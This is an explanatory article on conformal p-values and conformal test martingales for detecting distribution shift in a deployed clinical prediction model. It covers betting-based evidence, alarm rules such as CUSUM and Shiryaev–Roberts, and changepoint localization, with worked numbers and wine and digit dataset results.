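A small p-value is evidence of a shift only because the shifts that worry the hospital make small values more common. How much more common depends on the shift. A low probability under the null hypothesis isn't enough on its own. A randomized p-value between 0.50 and 0.52 has a probability of 2% under that hypothesis, the same as one of 0.02 or less, and nobody would raise an alarm over it.

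In the simplest case, each observation is a number that serves as its own score. Before the shift it follows N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Afterwards it follows N(2,1), the same curve moved 2 to the right. If the calibration set is very large, p is practically the area of the original curve above the new observation, so p ≤ 0.05 means that the observation is at least 1.645. This has probability 0.05 before the shift and about 0.64 after it, because 1.645 is then 0.355 standard deviations below the mean. A p-value between 0.50 and 0.52 becomes rarer after the shift, falling from 2% to about 0.3%. Under the null hypothesis it is as unlikely as a value below 0.02, but it is evidence that this shift has not happened.

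A value of at most 0.05 is therefore about 13 times as probable after the shift as before it. Whether the hospital should now believe in a shift depends on how probable one was to begin with. Suppose it puts the probability at 1% before the patient arrives. Bayes' rule then gives

P(shift | p ≤ 0.05) = 0.01 × 0.64 / (0.01 × 0.64 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 11%.

The probability of a shift has risen more than tenfold, but a shift is still much less likely than no change. Out of 10,000 situations like this, 100 would involve a shift, and about 64 of those would give a small p-value, as would about 495 of the 9,900 without a shift. If the hospital had already heard of a new strain in the region and put the probability of a shift at 50%, the same result would raise it to 93%.

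This calculation uses only the fact that p was no larger than 0.05. A hospital that knows the exact value x of the observation can do better by comparing the heights of the two curves at x. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, is e^(2x−2) in this example.

| Exact p-value | Likelihood ratio, shift to no shift | Probability of a shift, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 3.5% |
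| 0.02 | 8.2 | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | 14 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 65 | 40% |

A p-value of exactly 0.05 is weaker evidence than "p ≤ 0.05" suggests, because "p ≤ 0.05" also covers much smaller values. A p-value is also not the probability that nothing has changed. Here, the probability of no shift is still about 92% when p = 0.02.

To calculate the probability of a shift directly, the hospital would need a prior probability, which is hard to justify for something like a new strain. It would also need to know what the scores look like after the shift, which it doesn't. The false alarm rate of a conformal test requires neither. The p-value gives a weaker statement under much weaker assumptions, and a reader who has a prior can still combine it with the p-value.

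The null hypothesis can also be false without a shift after launch, because the data are serially dependent or the calibration set was badly chosen. For example, the calibration set may include patients from the training data, whose scores are too low. Vovk and colleagues recognized this second possibility in 1999, when they named a faulty training set as one explanation for low credibility. The p-value compares the calibration data with the deployed data, so it cannot show which of them is at fault.

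### A thousand patients, or one odd one

If a hospital computes a p-value for each of 1,000 new patients and nothing has changed, about 50 of the values will be below 0.05. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise note that an anomaly detector using this threshold will flag up to one in twenty normal observations by chance. With only 20 patients, the probability of at least one value below 0.05 would be 64% if the p-values were independent. A hospital that waits for its first small p-value will therefore eventually find one, even if nothing has changed.

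Lowering the threshold solves this. To keep the probability of any false alarm among 1,000 patients below 5%, the hospital could divide 0.05 by 1,000 and reject only when the p-value is at most 0.00005. But because the p-value cannot fall below 1/(n+1), this would take at least 19,999 calibration patients. The test would also lose most of its power. In the example with the two bell curves, a shifted observation would lead to a rejection only about 3% of the time.

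The whole collection of p-values is far more informative than the smallest one. After the shift from N(0,1) to N(2,1), about 640 of the 1,000 values would be below 0.05, and nobody could mistake that for the 50 or so expected by chance. (The number expected by chance also depends somewhat on the particular calibration set, which all the comparisons share.)

One strange patient also doesn't establish a shift. A 101-year-old with a rare metabolic disease may come from the same population as everyone else, so the null hypothesis is true and the small p-value is a false alarm. Or the patient may be a one-off transfer from a specialist hospital abroad. The null hypothesis is then false, because this patient comes from another distribution, but the next patient will be as ordinary as before. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025)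 illustrates the difference between a single spike and a genuine change with an example about drinking water. When a filter fails at a treatment plant, the change is genuine because contamination stays high day after day.

A single p-value cannot separate the two cases. Conformal anomaly detection doesn't require that separation, because it uses the same formula to find individual observations that deserve a closer look, such as the odd patient. Shift monitoring needs evidence from several observations.

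### Values close to 1

Some shifts make p-values larger because the new data look more ordinary than the old data. If the scores move from N(0,1) to N(−2,1), the probability of a p-value of at most 0.05 falls to about 0.0001, and the probability of one of at least 0.95 rises to 0.64. Suppose a software update makes a hospital's system replace every missing laboratory result with the average. If the score measures distance from a typical patient, patients with many missing results will have low scores and large p-values, although the model now has less information about them.

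To detect changes in either direction, a tester can reject when p is at most 0.025 or at least 0.975. The false alarm rate is still 5% if the p-values are randomized. If they are conservative, the rate may exceed 5%, because ties push the p-values up and the guarantee P(p ≤ α) ≤ α does not limit how often large ones occur. The two-sided test also has somewhat less power. For the move to N(2,1), the probability of rejection falls from 0.64 to 0.52.

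If the standard deviation of the scores triples and the mean stays the same, about 29% of the p-values fall below 0.05 and another 29% above 0.95. If the standard deviation halves instead, the p-values gather around 0.5 and almost none fall in either of those ranges. No single p-value would then look suspicious, and only the crowding of many p-values in the middle could reveal the change.

### What depends on the score

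As in other permutation tests, the choice of score affects the strength of the evidence but not the validity of the p-value. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* illustrates this by classifying an iris as *setosa* or *versicolor* from its sepal length, using the sepal lengths of 24 other plants from the two species. The 25th plant is a *versicolor*, and its sepal length of 6.8 is the largest in the sample. The tutorial gives the p-values for both labels under three scores.

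| Score | p if *setosa* | p if *versicolor* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest plant of the same species, divided by distance to the nearest of the other | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Distance from the average of the species | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Being on the wrong side of a boundary between the species | 0.08 | 1 |

With its correct label, the same plant has a p-value of 0.32, 0.08 or 1, depending on the score, and all three are valid. The plant is unusually long for a *versicolor*, so a score that measures distance from the species average gives it a low p-value, 0.08. A score that measures only whether the plant is on the correct side of the boundary gives it 0, the lowest possible score, and therefore a p-value of 1. Someone who computed all three p-values and reported the smallest would lose the guarantee, because choosing the smallest makes low p-values more likely.

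Only the ranks of the scores matter, so squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change the p-value. The most powerful score for a given shift is the likelihood ratio between the new distribution and the old one. In the example with the bell curves, this ratio rises with x and so ranks the observations as x does, which means no score can do better than the 0.64 calculated above. If the scores had moved down instead, the best ranking would be the reverse. A hospital doesn't know the new distribution in advance, so it can't compute the ratio. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct a substitute from data and prove that the difference in power shrinks to zero as the sample grows. But their method is meant for a complete record in which a change may already have happened, and the first patient after a change doesn't provide one.

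The test cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the score unchanged, however much data the tester collects. Entropy misses pure concept shift for this reason. It can even miss a change in the predictions themselves, because it is the same for a risk of 8% as for a risk of 92%. If every predicted risk *r* became 1 − *r* overnight, the model would predict sepsis for nearly everyone it used to rate as low-risk, but the entropies would not change. A monitor that ranked the predicted risks themselves would quickly detect the change. Using several scores reduces the chance of missing a shift, but each additional test adds false alarms unless the tester lowers the thresholds. With five scores, testing each at 0.01 keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

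### The same p-value inside a prediction set

A conformal prediction set contains every label that a conformal test would not reject. Given a new patient's data X, the method tries each possible label y, computes the p-value that the patient would have with this label, and keeps the label if the p-value is above α:

C(X) = {y : p(X, y) > α}.

With 99 calibration patients, α = 0.1 and the absolute residual as the score, a label stays in the set if at least 10 calibration scores are at least as large as its own, so its score must not exceed the 90th smallest. Suppose this cutoff is 0.60. For a patient with a predicted risk of 8%, the label "no sepsis" has a score of 0.08 and stays, while "sepsis" has a score of 0.92 and drops out. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, both labels score 0.50 and stay, because the prediction is too uncertain to rule either out.

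The set misses the true label exactly when that label's p-value is at most α. Because the p-value is valid, this happens with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, the sets therefore cover the true label between 90% and 91% of the time.

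The prediction set is empty exactly when the credibility, the largest p-value over all labels, is at most α. In the iris example with the nearest-neighbour score, the set is empty at α = 1/3, which *A tutorial on conformal prediction* interprets as a sign that the plant is unusual for either species. An empty set is useful for monitoring because we can detect it without knowing the true label. Since the credibility is never smaller than the p-value of the true label, it is a valid but conservative p-value. A hospital could compute the credibility months before it learned whether the patient had sepsis.

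The test and the prediction set both assume exchangeability, so evidence against it is also evidence against the basis of the coverage guarantee. The proof of that guarantee requires the new patient to be equally likely to occupy any position in the ranking. Once that fails, the proof no longer puts any lower limit on coverage, but the coverage itself may have fallen, risen or stayed the same. If the score follows the bell curves, a set with a 95% target covers the truth only 36% of the time after the move to N(2,1), but 99.99% of the time after the move to N(−2,1), although exchangeability fails equally badly in both cases. For a sepsis model, an influx of young adults whose risk is easy to predict could raise coverage in this way.

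What a small p-value shows also depends on the score used for the test. If a hospital tests entropy and finds a shift, it has learned that the predictions have changed, but not directly whether the residuals have. A test based on residuals can't detect a shift that leaves their distribution unchanged. Such a shift doesn't alter the overall coverage of prediction sets built from those residuals, though errors may still move from one group of patients to another.

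If the hospital tests the residuals at the same α it uses for its sets, a rejection and a miss are the same event. One rejection at 0.1 means one 90% set failed to contain the truth, which the guarantee allows one time in ten. A single p-value above α doesn't show that coverage has held, either. If the scores shift only slightly, from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), the coverage of a 95% set drops to 87%, so a single p-value fails to reject at 0.05 with probability 87%. To find out whether coverage has fallen, the hospital has to wait for the labels of many patients and count the misses.

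## Adding up evidence over a stream of data, from 2003

One small p-value is weak evidence, and a hospital that computes thousands of them will find some small ones by chance. In 2003, Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman proposed a way to combine the p-values in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*. In their method, an imaginary bettor gambles on each p-value. The bets are fair if the data are exchangeable, so a large gain is evidence that they are not.

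### Why online p-values are independent

The bettor stakes all her winnings on each new p-value, which is fair only if the earlier ones don't help her to predict it. With a fixed calibration set they do help. If the 99 calibration patients happen to have unusually low scores, one new patient after another will look strange. The 2003 method avoids this by letting every patient join the comparison set on arrival. The randomized p-value of the nth patient is then

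pₙ = (Gₙ + uₙ·Eₙ) / n,

where Gₙ and Eₙ count the larger and the equal scores among the first n, as before, and uₙ is a fresh random number. The calibration patients come first in the sequence and receive p-values too. As Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, state the result, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 whenever the observations are exchangeable.

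An example with three patients, whose scores are a < b < c, shows why. The table lists the six orders in which they can arrive and each patient's rank on arrival, with the highest score ranked first.

| Order of arrival | Place of the second patient among two | Place of the third among three |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 1 |
| acb | 1 | 2 |
| bca | 1 | 3 |
| bac | 2 | 1 |
| cab | 2 | 2 |
| cba | 2 | 3 |

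Each of the 2 × 3 combinations of places occurs in exactly one of the six orders. The orders are equally likely under the null hypothesis, so the combinations are too, and the second patient's place doesn't help predict the third's.

The general proof, which allows ties, works backwards from the end of the stream. Take a stream of N observations and suppose we know the bag of the first n and the value of every observation after the nth. Exchangeability makes the nth observation equally likely to be any member of that bag, so pₙ is uniform, by the same argument as for a single p-value. Knowing the later p-values as well would not change this, because they don't depend on the order of the first n observations. To compute pₙ₊₁, for example, we need only the (n+1)th observation, a random number, and the bag of the first n. So pₙ is uniform whatever values pₙ₊₁, …, p_N take. Applying this to n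 = N−1, then N−2, and so on down to 1 shows that all the p-values are independent.

The price is that shifted patients also join the comparison set, which gradually makes later ones look ordinary (test-time contamination).

### A fair game

Before each p-value arrives, the bettor chooses a betting function f, which multiplies her money by f(p) if the p-value turns out to be p. The function must never be negative, and its integral from 0 to 1 must equal 1. For a uniform p-value, that integral is the average return, so she neither gains nor loses on average. She starts with 1 and stakes everything each time, which gives her after n rounds a wealth of

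Sₙ = f₁(p₁) · f₂(p₂) · … · fₙ(pₙ).

She may choose fₙ in the light of the earlier p-values. Under the null hypothesis, her average wealth after the next round, given the p-values so far, is

Sₙ₋₁ · ∫₀¹ fₙ(p) dp = Sₙ₋₁.

A process with this property is a martingale. A test martingale also starts at 1 and never becomes negative. The one here is a conformal test martingale (CTM) because the bets are on conformal p-values. Vovk's running measure of evidence for the USPS digits was the wealth of such a bettor.

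In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that, under the null hypothesis,

P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the bettor quits as soon as her wealth reaches c. In a fair game, quitting cannot raise her average wealth above 1. If she reaches c with probability q, her average wealth is at least qc, so q is at most 1/c. A hospital that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every patient for decades. A test with this property is called anytime-valid.

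Suppose the p-values are 0.02, 0.10, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.01. The table compares two bettors. One always uses f(p) = 1 − (p − 0.5), and the other always uses f(p) = 0.5/√p. Both functions integrate to 1.

| p-value | Return of 1 − (p − 0.5) | Wealth | Return of 0.5/√p | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.07 | 1.58 | 5.59 |
| 0.04 | 1.46 | 3.03 | 2.50 | 13.98 |
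| 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.63 | 0.91 | 12.76 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 5.41 | 5.00 | 63.79 |

The second bettor passes 20 at the fifth patient. The first ends with 5.4 and could not have raised an alarm before the eighth patient, because her bet never multiplies her money by more than 1.5. The second bet is riskier, as it loses money on every p-value above 0.25.

If nothing has changed, both bettors will probably lose nearly all their wealth. After 100 uniform p-values, the first bettor typically has about 0.01 left and the second about four billionths. Each bettor's average wealth is still 1, because a few rare sequences produce very large gains. This decay doesn't weaken the false alarm guarantee, but it makes a late change much harder to detect.

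### Choosing the bets

A hospital that computed both wealths and reported the larger would lose the guarantee. It can instead give each bettor half the money at the start, which makes the combined wealth (5.4 + 63.8)/2, or about 35. This is a valid test martingale because an average of fair games is fair. A mixture can also include infinitely many bets. The function 0.5/√p is εp^(ε−1) with ε = 0.5, and spreading the initial money evenly over all values of ε between 0 and 1 gives a wealth of about 40 on the same p-values. The best single value, ε ≈ 0.33, would have given 107, but the hospital could not have identified it beforehand.

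In 2012 Valentina Fedorova and colleagues determined which bets make the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average. *Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2022) restates their theorem, which is that the best betting function is the true probability density of the next p-value, given the earlier ones. In the example where scores move from N(0,1) to N(2,1) and the comparison set is very large, this density is the likelihood ratio calculated earlier. Betting with it would turn the five p-values into a wealth of about 355.

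The hospital doesn't know this density. With Fedorova and colleagues' plug-in martingale, the bettor estimates it from the p-values seen so far and bets on the estimate. If the estimate is bad, the bettor loses money, but the false alarm rate stays controlled. The more serious weakness is that the estimate is slow to reflect a change after a long quiet period, because most past p-values are uniform.

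The Simple Jumper, which Vovk and colleagues used in *Retrain or not retrain*, reacts faster. It divides the money equally among three accounts. One bets on small p-values, multiplying its money by 1 − (p − 0.5) each round. Another bets on large p-values, multiplying its money by 1 + (p − 0.5), and the third does not bet. Before each round, every account puts a fraction J of its money, usually 1%, into a pool that the three then share equally, so an account that was losing before the change still has money to bet with afterwards. On the five p-values above, the Simple Jumper ends with only about 2.1, because two thirds of its money starts out idle or on the wrong side.

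It also has a blind spot. When the scores spread out in both directions, the p-values crowd towards both 0 and 1, and the gains on one side cancel the losses on the other. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, added curved bets to deal with this. The Simple Jumper's straight lines correspond to the first of the shifted Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The second gives the bet

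f(p) = 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1).

With ε = 0.5, the function equals 1.5 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle, so the evidence against exchangeability grows when p-values cluster near 0 and 1. With ε = −0.5, it grows when they cluster around 0.5. Functions of higher degree respond to more complicated patterns.

A jumper that combines three degrees, with five values of ε for each, needs 125 accounts, and after a change only a small part of the shared money reaches the right one. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this the "jumping tax". His alternative runs a separate jumper for each degree, with 15 accounts in all, and multiplies their bets together, with a correction that keeps the game fair.

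He tested these on the Wine Quality dataset, which has chemical measurements and quality ratings for 1,599 red and 4,898 white wines. The first 1,599 wines in each ordering were the initial data, and the bettors bet on the other 4,898. The table gives the final wealth as a power of ten.

| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degrees 1–3, joint accounts | Degrees 1–3, separate jumpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
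| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −18.4 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
| Original file | 56.2 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

The version that needs less computation does almost as well as the other, and both end with far more wealth than the Simple Jumper (degree 1). But an alarm needs only a wealth of 20 or 100, and wealth gained after that doesn't make it come sooner. In a second experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a model on white wines and counted how many red ones arrived before the alarm. With a threshold of 100, the median was 86 for the Simple Jumper and 83 for degrees 1 and 2 together. With a threshold of a million, the medians were 165 and 141. The practical advantage was therefore small, at least for this change, which moves the p-values mainly in one direction.

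His recommended default averages five jumpers with values of J from 0.0001 to 1. The jumper with J = 1 redistributes all its money before every round, so its gains and losses cancel and its wealth stays at exactly 1. The average therefore never falls below 1/5, which solves much of the decay problem.

### Why the bettor must not see the data

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing exchangeability* that, for sequences of zeros and ones, a bettor who sees the data can never make money in a game that is fair under the exchangeability null. This is a reason to bet on p-values even when the scores themselves are available.

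Suppose a bettor has watched some tosses of a coin and bets on the next one, multiplying her money by a if it lands heads and by b if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, her average return is θa + (1 − θ)b. The null hypothesis includes every θ, and no finite record of tosses rules out any value between 0 and 1. A fair game therefore requires an average return of 1 for every such θ, so a = b = 1. If the game may also be unfavourable to her, a and b can be smaller than 1 but never larger, so her wealth can only stay the same or fall.

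Ramdas and colleagues reached this result by a more general argument. Someone who chooses a coin for each toss based on the results so far can produce any distribution over binary sequences. If a game gives the bettor no advantage with any single coin, it also gives her none when the coin changes between tosses. Her expected wealth therefore cannot grow under any distribution, exchangeable or not.

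A CTM avoids this because its bettor sees only the p-values, not the data. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, with heads scored 1 and tails 0. The second p-value exceeds 0.5 with probability 3/4 if the first toss is heads and 1/4 if it is tails. Someone who had seen the first toss could use this to make money even though the null hypothesis was true. The CTM bettor knows only the first p-value, which is random noise, so for her the probability is the average of the two cases, 1/2.

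Because of this secrecy, the average wealth at stopping is guaranteed to be at most 1 only if the decision to stop depends on the p-values alone. A hospital that looks at raw patient records to decide when to stop can't interpret its final wealth as evidence in the usual way. Its alarm rule is still safe, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, and stopping early can't increase that probability.

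### Many games at once

Ramdas and colleagues also found a way to let the bettor see the data. She plays a separate game against each possible coin, and only the smallest of her fortunes counts. If the true coin has θ = 0.3, the game against that coin is fair, and the smallest fortune can't exceed her fortune in that game. The smallest fortune therefore has an expected value of at most 1 whenever she stops. A nonnegative process with this property for every distribution in the null hypothesis is an e-process, and Ville's threshold of 20 also applies to it.

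Her fortune against a given coin is the probability of the observed sequence under her theory, divided by its probability under that coin. Suppose she predicted that the tosses would alternate, starting with tails, and the first six do. They have probability 1 under her theory. The coin that makes them most probable is a fair one, under which they have probability 1/64, so her smallest fortune against any coin is 64.

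Ramdas and colleagues replaced such a precise prediction with an average over all Markov chains, which are sequences where each value depends only on the one before. They proved that the resulting e-process, R, grows exponentially on data from almost any chain that isn't a sequence of independent tosses. The exceptions are chains that can get stuck on one value. They applied R to rainfall records for 4,404 days in North London, 59% of them wet, and could safely reject the hypothesis that wet and dry days were exchangeable. But R shrinks to zero on a sequence that repeats two zeros and two ones forever, even though the pattern is obvious, because each value is followed equally often by a zero and by a one.

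The method also doesn't extend to most patient data. If every record is different, some exchangeable distribution puts all its probability on exactly the records that arrived. Vovk and colleagues point out that the bettor's fortune against that distribution is zero, so the minimum is zero too.

### How much the p-values lose

Binary data make it possible to measure how much a bettor loses by seeing only p-values. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, simulated 5,000 independent observations with a 10% chance of a one, followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance. Ramdas and colleagues had already used this set-up, on which R grew to more than 10²⁰. A CTM designed with knowledge of both percentages and the time of the change ended with about 10²⁵⁶. The benchmark, a likelihood ratio that uses the same knowledge and the data themselves, reached 10²⁵⁹. Seeing only p-values therefore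 reduced the final value by a factor of about a thousand, which is tiny on this scale. A CTM without this knowledge, which gradually moved money from an idle account to a grid of different bets, reached 10¹⁹⁵.

The comparison favors the CTM, because R was built for Markov chains. In 2022 Vovk and colleagues used data of that kind. In their easy case, each of 10,000 values matches the previous one with probability 0.9, like the serially dependent patient scores described earlier. In the hard case the probability is 0.6. R ended at about 10¹⁶⁶⁰ in the easy case and 10⁹⁰ in the hard one. The Simple Jumper did poorly because ones and zeros are equally common and the p-values don't tend to be high or low overall, which leaves evidence only in how each p-value relates to the one before.

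Their Bayes–Kelly martingale bets on this relationship and roughly matched R in both cases, but they gave it the chain's exact probabilities, which R does not use. They also describe a simplified version that uses only the last two p-values. In the easy case, if the previous p-value was at most 0.5, it returns 1.8 when the next one is also at most 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. The simplified version was usually weaker, but on 10,000 observations it stayed comparable on the logarithmic scale.

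Saha and Ramdas found another compromise in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*. Their bettor sees all the past data and the next two values, but not the order of those two. Under the null hypothesis both orders have probability 1/2, and she can bet on which one occurred. Suppose each value matches the previous one with probability 0.9, the last value was 0, and the next two are a 0 and a 1. The order 0, 1 has probability 0.9 × 0.1 and the order 1, 0 has probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the first is nine times as likely. Her bet multiplies her money by 1.8 if the order is 0, 1 and by 0.2 if it is 1, 0. In practice she has to estimate these probabilities as she goes.

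Saha and Ramdas proved that the bettor's wealth grows exponentially when the data come from Markov chains or a standard model of dependent measurements. At the time, nobody had proved a comparable result for CTMs. In simulations, the method beat the Simple Jumper on three of four Markov chains but did worse than R. Unlike R, it works for measurements on a continuous scale. It rejected exchangeability for hourly levels of six air pollutants in Beijing. The bettor may stop only after complete pairs.

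Pairwise betting is bad at detecting a sudden shift in a hospital's patients. Suppose patients are independent and their distribution jumps overnight. In every later pair, both patients come from the new distribution, so the two orders are equally likely and the bettor has nothing to bet on. Only a pair with one patient from each side of the jump could provide any evidence. The method is suited to data that depend on their recent past. A CTM can detect the jump because it compares new patients with all the earlier ones.

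### From evidence to an alarm

Much of the early work measured evidence, but a hospital also has to decide when to act. In 2017 Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues adapted CTMs to detect changes, choosing scores and betting functions for that purpose. Their "inductive" version also needs less computation, according to *Conformal changepoint localization* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025). An inductive method trains the scoring rule once on separate data, so it doesn't recompute the old scores whenever a patient arrives.

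The obvious rule, to raise an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches a threshold, works well at first and then deteriorates. When Vovk and colleagues simulated a million uniform p-values, the Simple Jumper's median final wealth was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. If the data then changed, the bettor would have to win back these losses before she could raise an alarm. Vovk and colleagues adapted two classical rules that don't have this problem.

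CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, measures growth from the most favourable starting point in the past:

γₙ = max (Sₙ / Sᵢ), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

Suppose 100 ordinary patients precede the five p-values of the earlier example, and the bettor uses 0.5/√p. After those 100 patients, her wealth has typically fallen to four billionths of its starting value, and the five small p-values raise it to less than a millionth. CUSUM reaches at least 64 because its calculation can start at the 101st patient.

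The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, from the 1960s, adds up the growth from every starting point:

ψₙ = Sₙ/S₀ + Sₙ/S₁ + … + Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁.

The Shiryaev–Roberts sum is the total wealth of a crowd of bettors, with one new bettor bringing 1 unit of money before each patient. After n patients the bettors have brought in n, and because the game is fair, they still hold n on average. If the hospital raises an alarm when their wealth reaches c, they must have brought in at least c on average by then. The average run length, which is the expected number of patients before a false alarm, is therefore at least c. CUSUM is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, so its average run length is at least as long with the same threshold.

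This guarantee is much weaker than Ville's. A threshold of 20 on the wealth keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, but with Shiryaev–Roberts the same threshold guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 patients apart on average. Hospitals would need thresholds in the thousands or millions, and would still have to expect a false alarm eventually. Ramdas and colleagues describe this as the tradeoff for a short detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

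The time to a false alarm can also vary widely around its average. Vovk and colleagues ran Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of a million on data without any change. The average time to an alarm was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000. Someone who retrained a model at every alarm would find it hard to plan ahead. For organizations that prefer to retrain on fixed dates, Vovk and colleagues proposed a scheme that calls for earlier retraining only on strong evidence. It splits the training data into three parts and runs a martingale for each part with a model trained on the other two. It raises an alarm when two of the three martingales reach 100 or two of their three CUSUM statistics reach 400,000. The researchers chose the second threshold by simulation for a planned life of a million observations, over which the scheme has at most a 3% chance of a false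 alarm.

The main experiment used the wines again. In each of 1,000 runs, they trained a model on 1,000 white wines to predict quality, continued with another 1,000 white wines as the calibration set, and then switched to red. The table shows the median number of red wines before the alarm, with a different threshold for each rule.

| Score | Wealth reaches 10² | CUSUM reaches 10⁴ | Shiryaev–Roberts reaches 10⁶ |
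|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| y − prediction, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| y − prediction, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Absolute residual, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute residual, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

The choice of score affects the delay far more than the choice of rule. Dropping the sign of the residual tripled the delay for the random forest, probably because the model's errors on red wines are mostly in one direction. With the score in the last row, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm during the 1,000 red wines. The fastest score doesn't use the quality ratings, so a hospital could use a similar score before labels arrive. It would detect a change in the inputs whether or not the predictions had become less accurate, and methods for distinguishing these cases came later.

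The three columns are nearly equal partly because the change came after only 1,000 calibration wines. At the rate of decay in the million-observation simulation, the Simple Jumper's wealth falls to about 0.02 over those 1,000 wines. It then has to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100, which is not very different from the 10,000-fold growth that CUSUM requires. If the change had come after 100,000 wines, the first rule would have been useless and CUSUM would have reacted about as fast as before.

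### Finding when the change happened

An alarm comes an unknown time after the change, but a hospital that wants to retrain its model needs to know which patients belong to the new distribution. Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a change. Hallberg Szabadváry repeats the idea, but neither gives an error rate for the result.

The CONCH algorithm of Dandapanthula and Ramdas does. It takes a complete record of n observations with one change somewhere in it and assumes only that the observations before the change are exchangeable, that those after it are too, and that the two groups are independent. It then tests every possible time t. If the change came just after the tth observation, two sets of conformal p-values should look uniform:

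- those of observations 1 to t, each ranked among the ones up to it;
- those of observations n down to t+1, each ranked among the ones from it to the end.

Writing the n p-values for each of the n − 1 candidate times side by side gives a matrix of conformal p-values.

For each side, the algorithm measures the largest gap, over all levels, between the proportion of p-values below a level and the proportion expected if they were uniform. It compares this gap with gaps from simulated data to get a single p-value for each side. If these two p-values are independent and m is the smaller, their combined p-value is 1 − (1 − m)². For example, 0.03 on the left and 0.60 on the right give 0.059. The algorithm keeps every t whose combined p-value exceeds 0.05, and the true time of the change is among them with probability at least 95%.

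Dandapanthula and Ramdas tried this on records with a known change, mostly using scores from classifiers that others had already trained.

| Change | Length of record | Last observation before the change | 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s to 7s | 1,000 | 400 | 371–432 |
| Positive to negative film reviews | 1,000 | 400 | 375–416 |
| 60% positive reviews to 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 249–583 |
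| Photographs of bears to beavers | 800 | 300 | 268–329 |

In another experiment, a phone's motion sensor recorded people climbing stairs and then standing still. The average reading hardly changed, so methods that look for a change in the mean would have worked poorly, but CONCH narrowed the time of the change to 24 candidates. The film reviews show how much precision depends on the size of the shift. A change from 60% to 40% positive would matter to most businesses, but the set of candidate times still covers a third of the record.

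The guarantee holds only if a change happened. Without one, the set is meaningless, so Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest first testing the whole record for exchangeability. The method also handles only one change, and its guarantee applies to a record of fixed length, whereas the length of a record that ends with an alarm depends on the data. The only method they knew of for that situation requires assumptions about the form of the distributions.

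In a second paper, *Conformal changepoint localization*, Hore and Ramdas (2026) kept the name CONCH for a more general framework that accepts any score for how plausible each candidate time is. They prove that the framework includes every confidence set for the time of the change that is valid without assumptions about the two distributions. They also show how to turn any rough estimate of the time, such as an engineer's rule of thumb, into a confidence set with guaranteed coverage.

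## Which kind of shift it is and whether it does harm, from 2020

When a CTM raises an alarm, a hospital learns that its new patients are not exchangeable with earlier ones, but not whether the patients, the disease or the link between the two has changed, or whether the model now makes more mistakes. Since 2020, researchers have approached these questions by changing the null hypothesis.

### Comparing patients who have the same label

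In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) divided the evidence against exchangeability into two parts for problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. One part is evidence of label shift, a change in P(Y), and the other is evidence of what he calls concept shift, a change in P(X | Y). Prinster and colleagues use "concept shift" for a change in P(Y | X) instead. In Vovk's example, doctors tell colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms. An epidemic causes label shift by changing how common each disease is, while a new variant causes concept shift by changing the symptoms.

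To find a change in P(X | Y), Vovk ranks each observation only among those with the same label. The label-conditional p-value is

p = (G + u·E) / m,

where m is the number of observations so far with that label, the new one included, and G and E count the larger and the equal scores among those m.

Suppose septic patients tend to have high scores and sepsis becomes twice as common in winter. High scores become more common, so ordinary conformal p-values tend to fall. Label-conditional p-values stay uniform, because septic patients still look like earlier septic patients. If a new strain then gives septic patients stranger symptoms, their label-conditional p-values fall as well. Evidence about a rare label accumulates slowly, though. If 2.2% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients include only about 22 septic cases.

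Label-conditional p-values are independent and uniform under a weaker condition than exchangeability. Only the rearrangements that leave the sequence of labels unchanged need to be equally probable. Vovk gives the example of someone writing a letter by hand. In English, "q" is almost always followed by "u", so the characters are far from exchangeable, but the writer's versions of "a" may still be exchangeable with one another.

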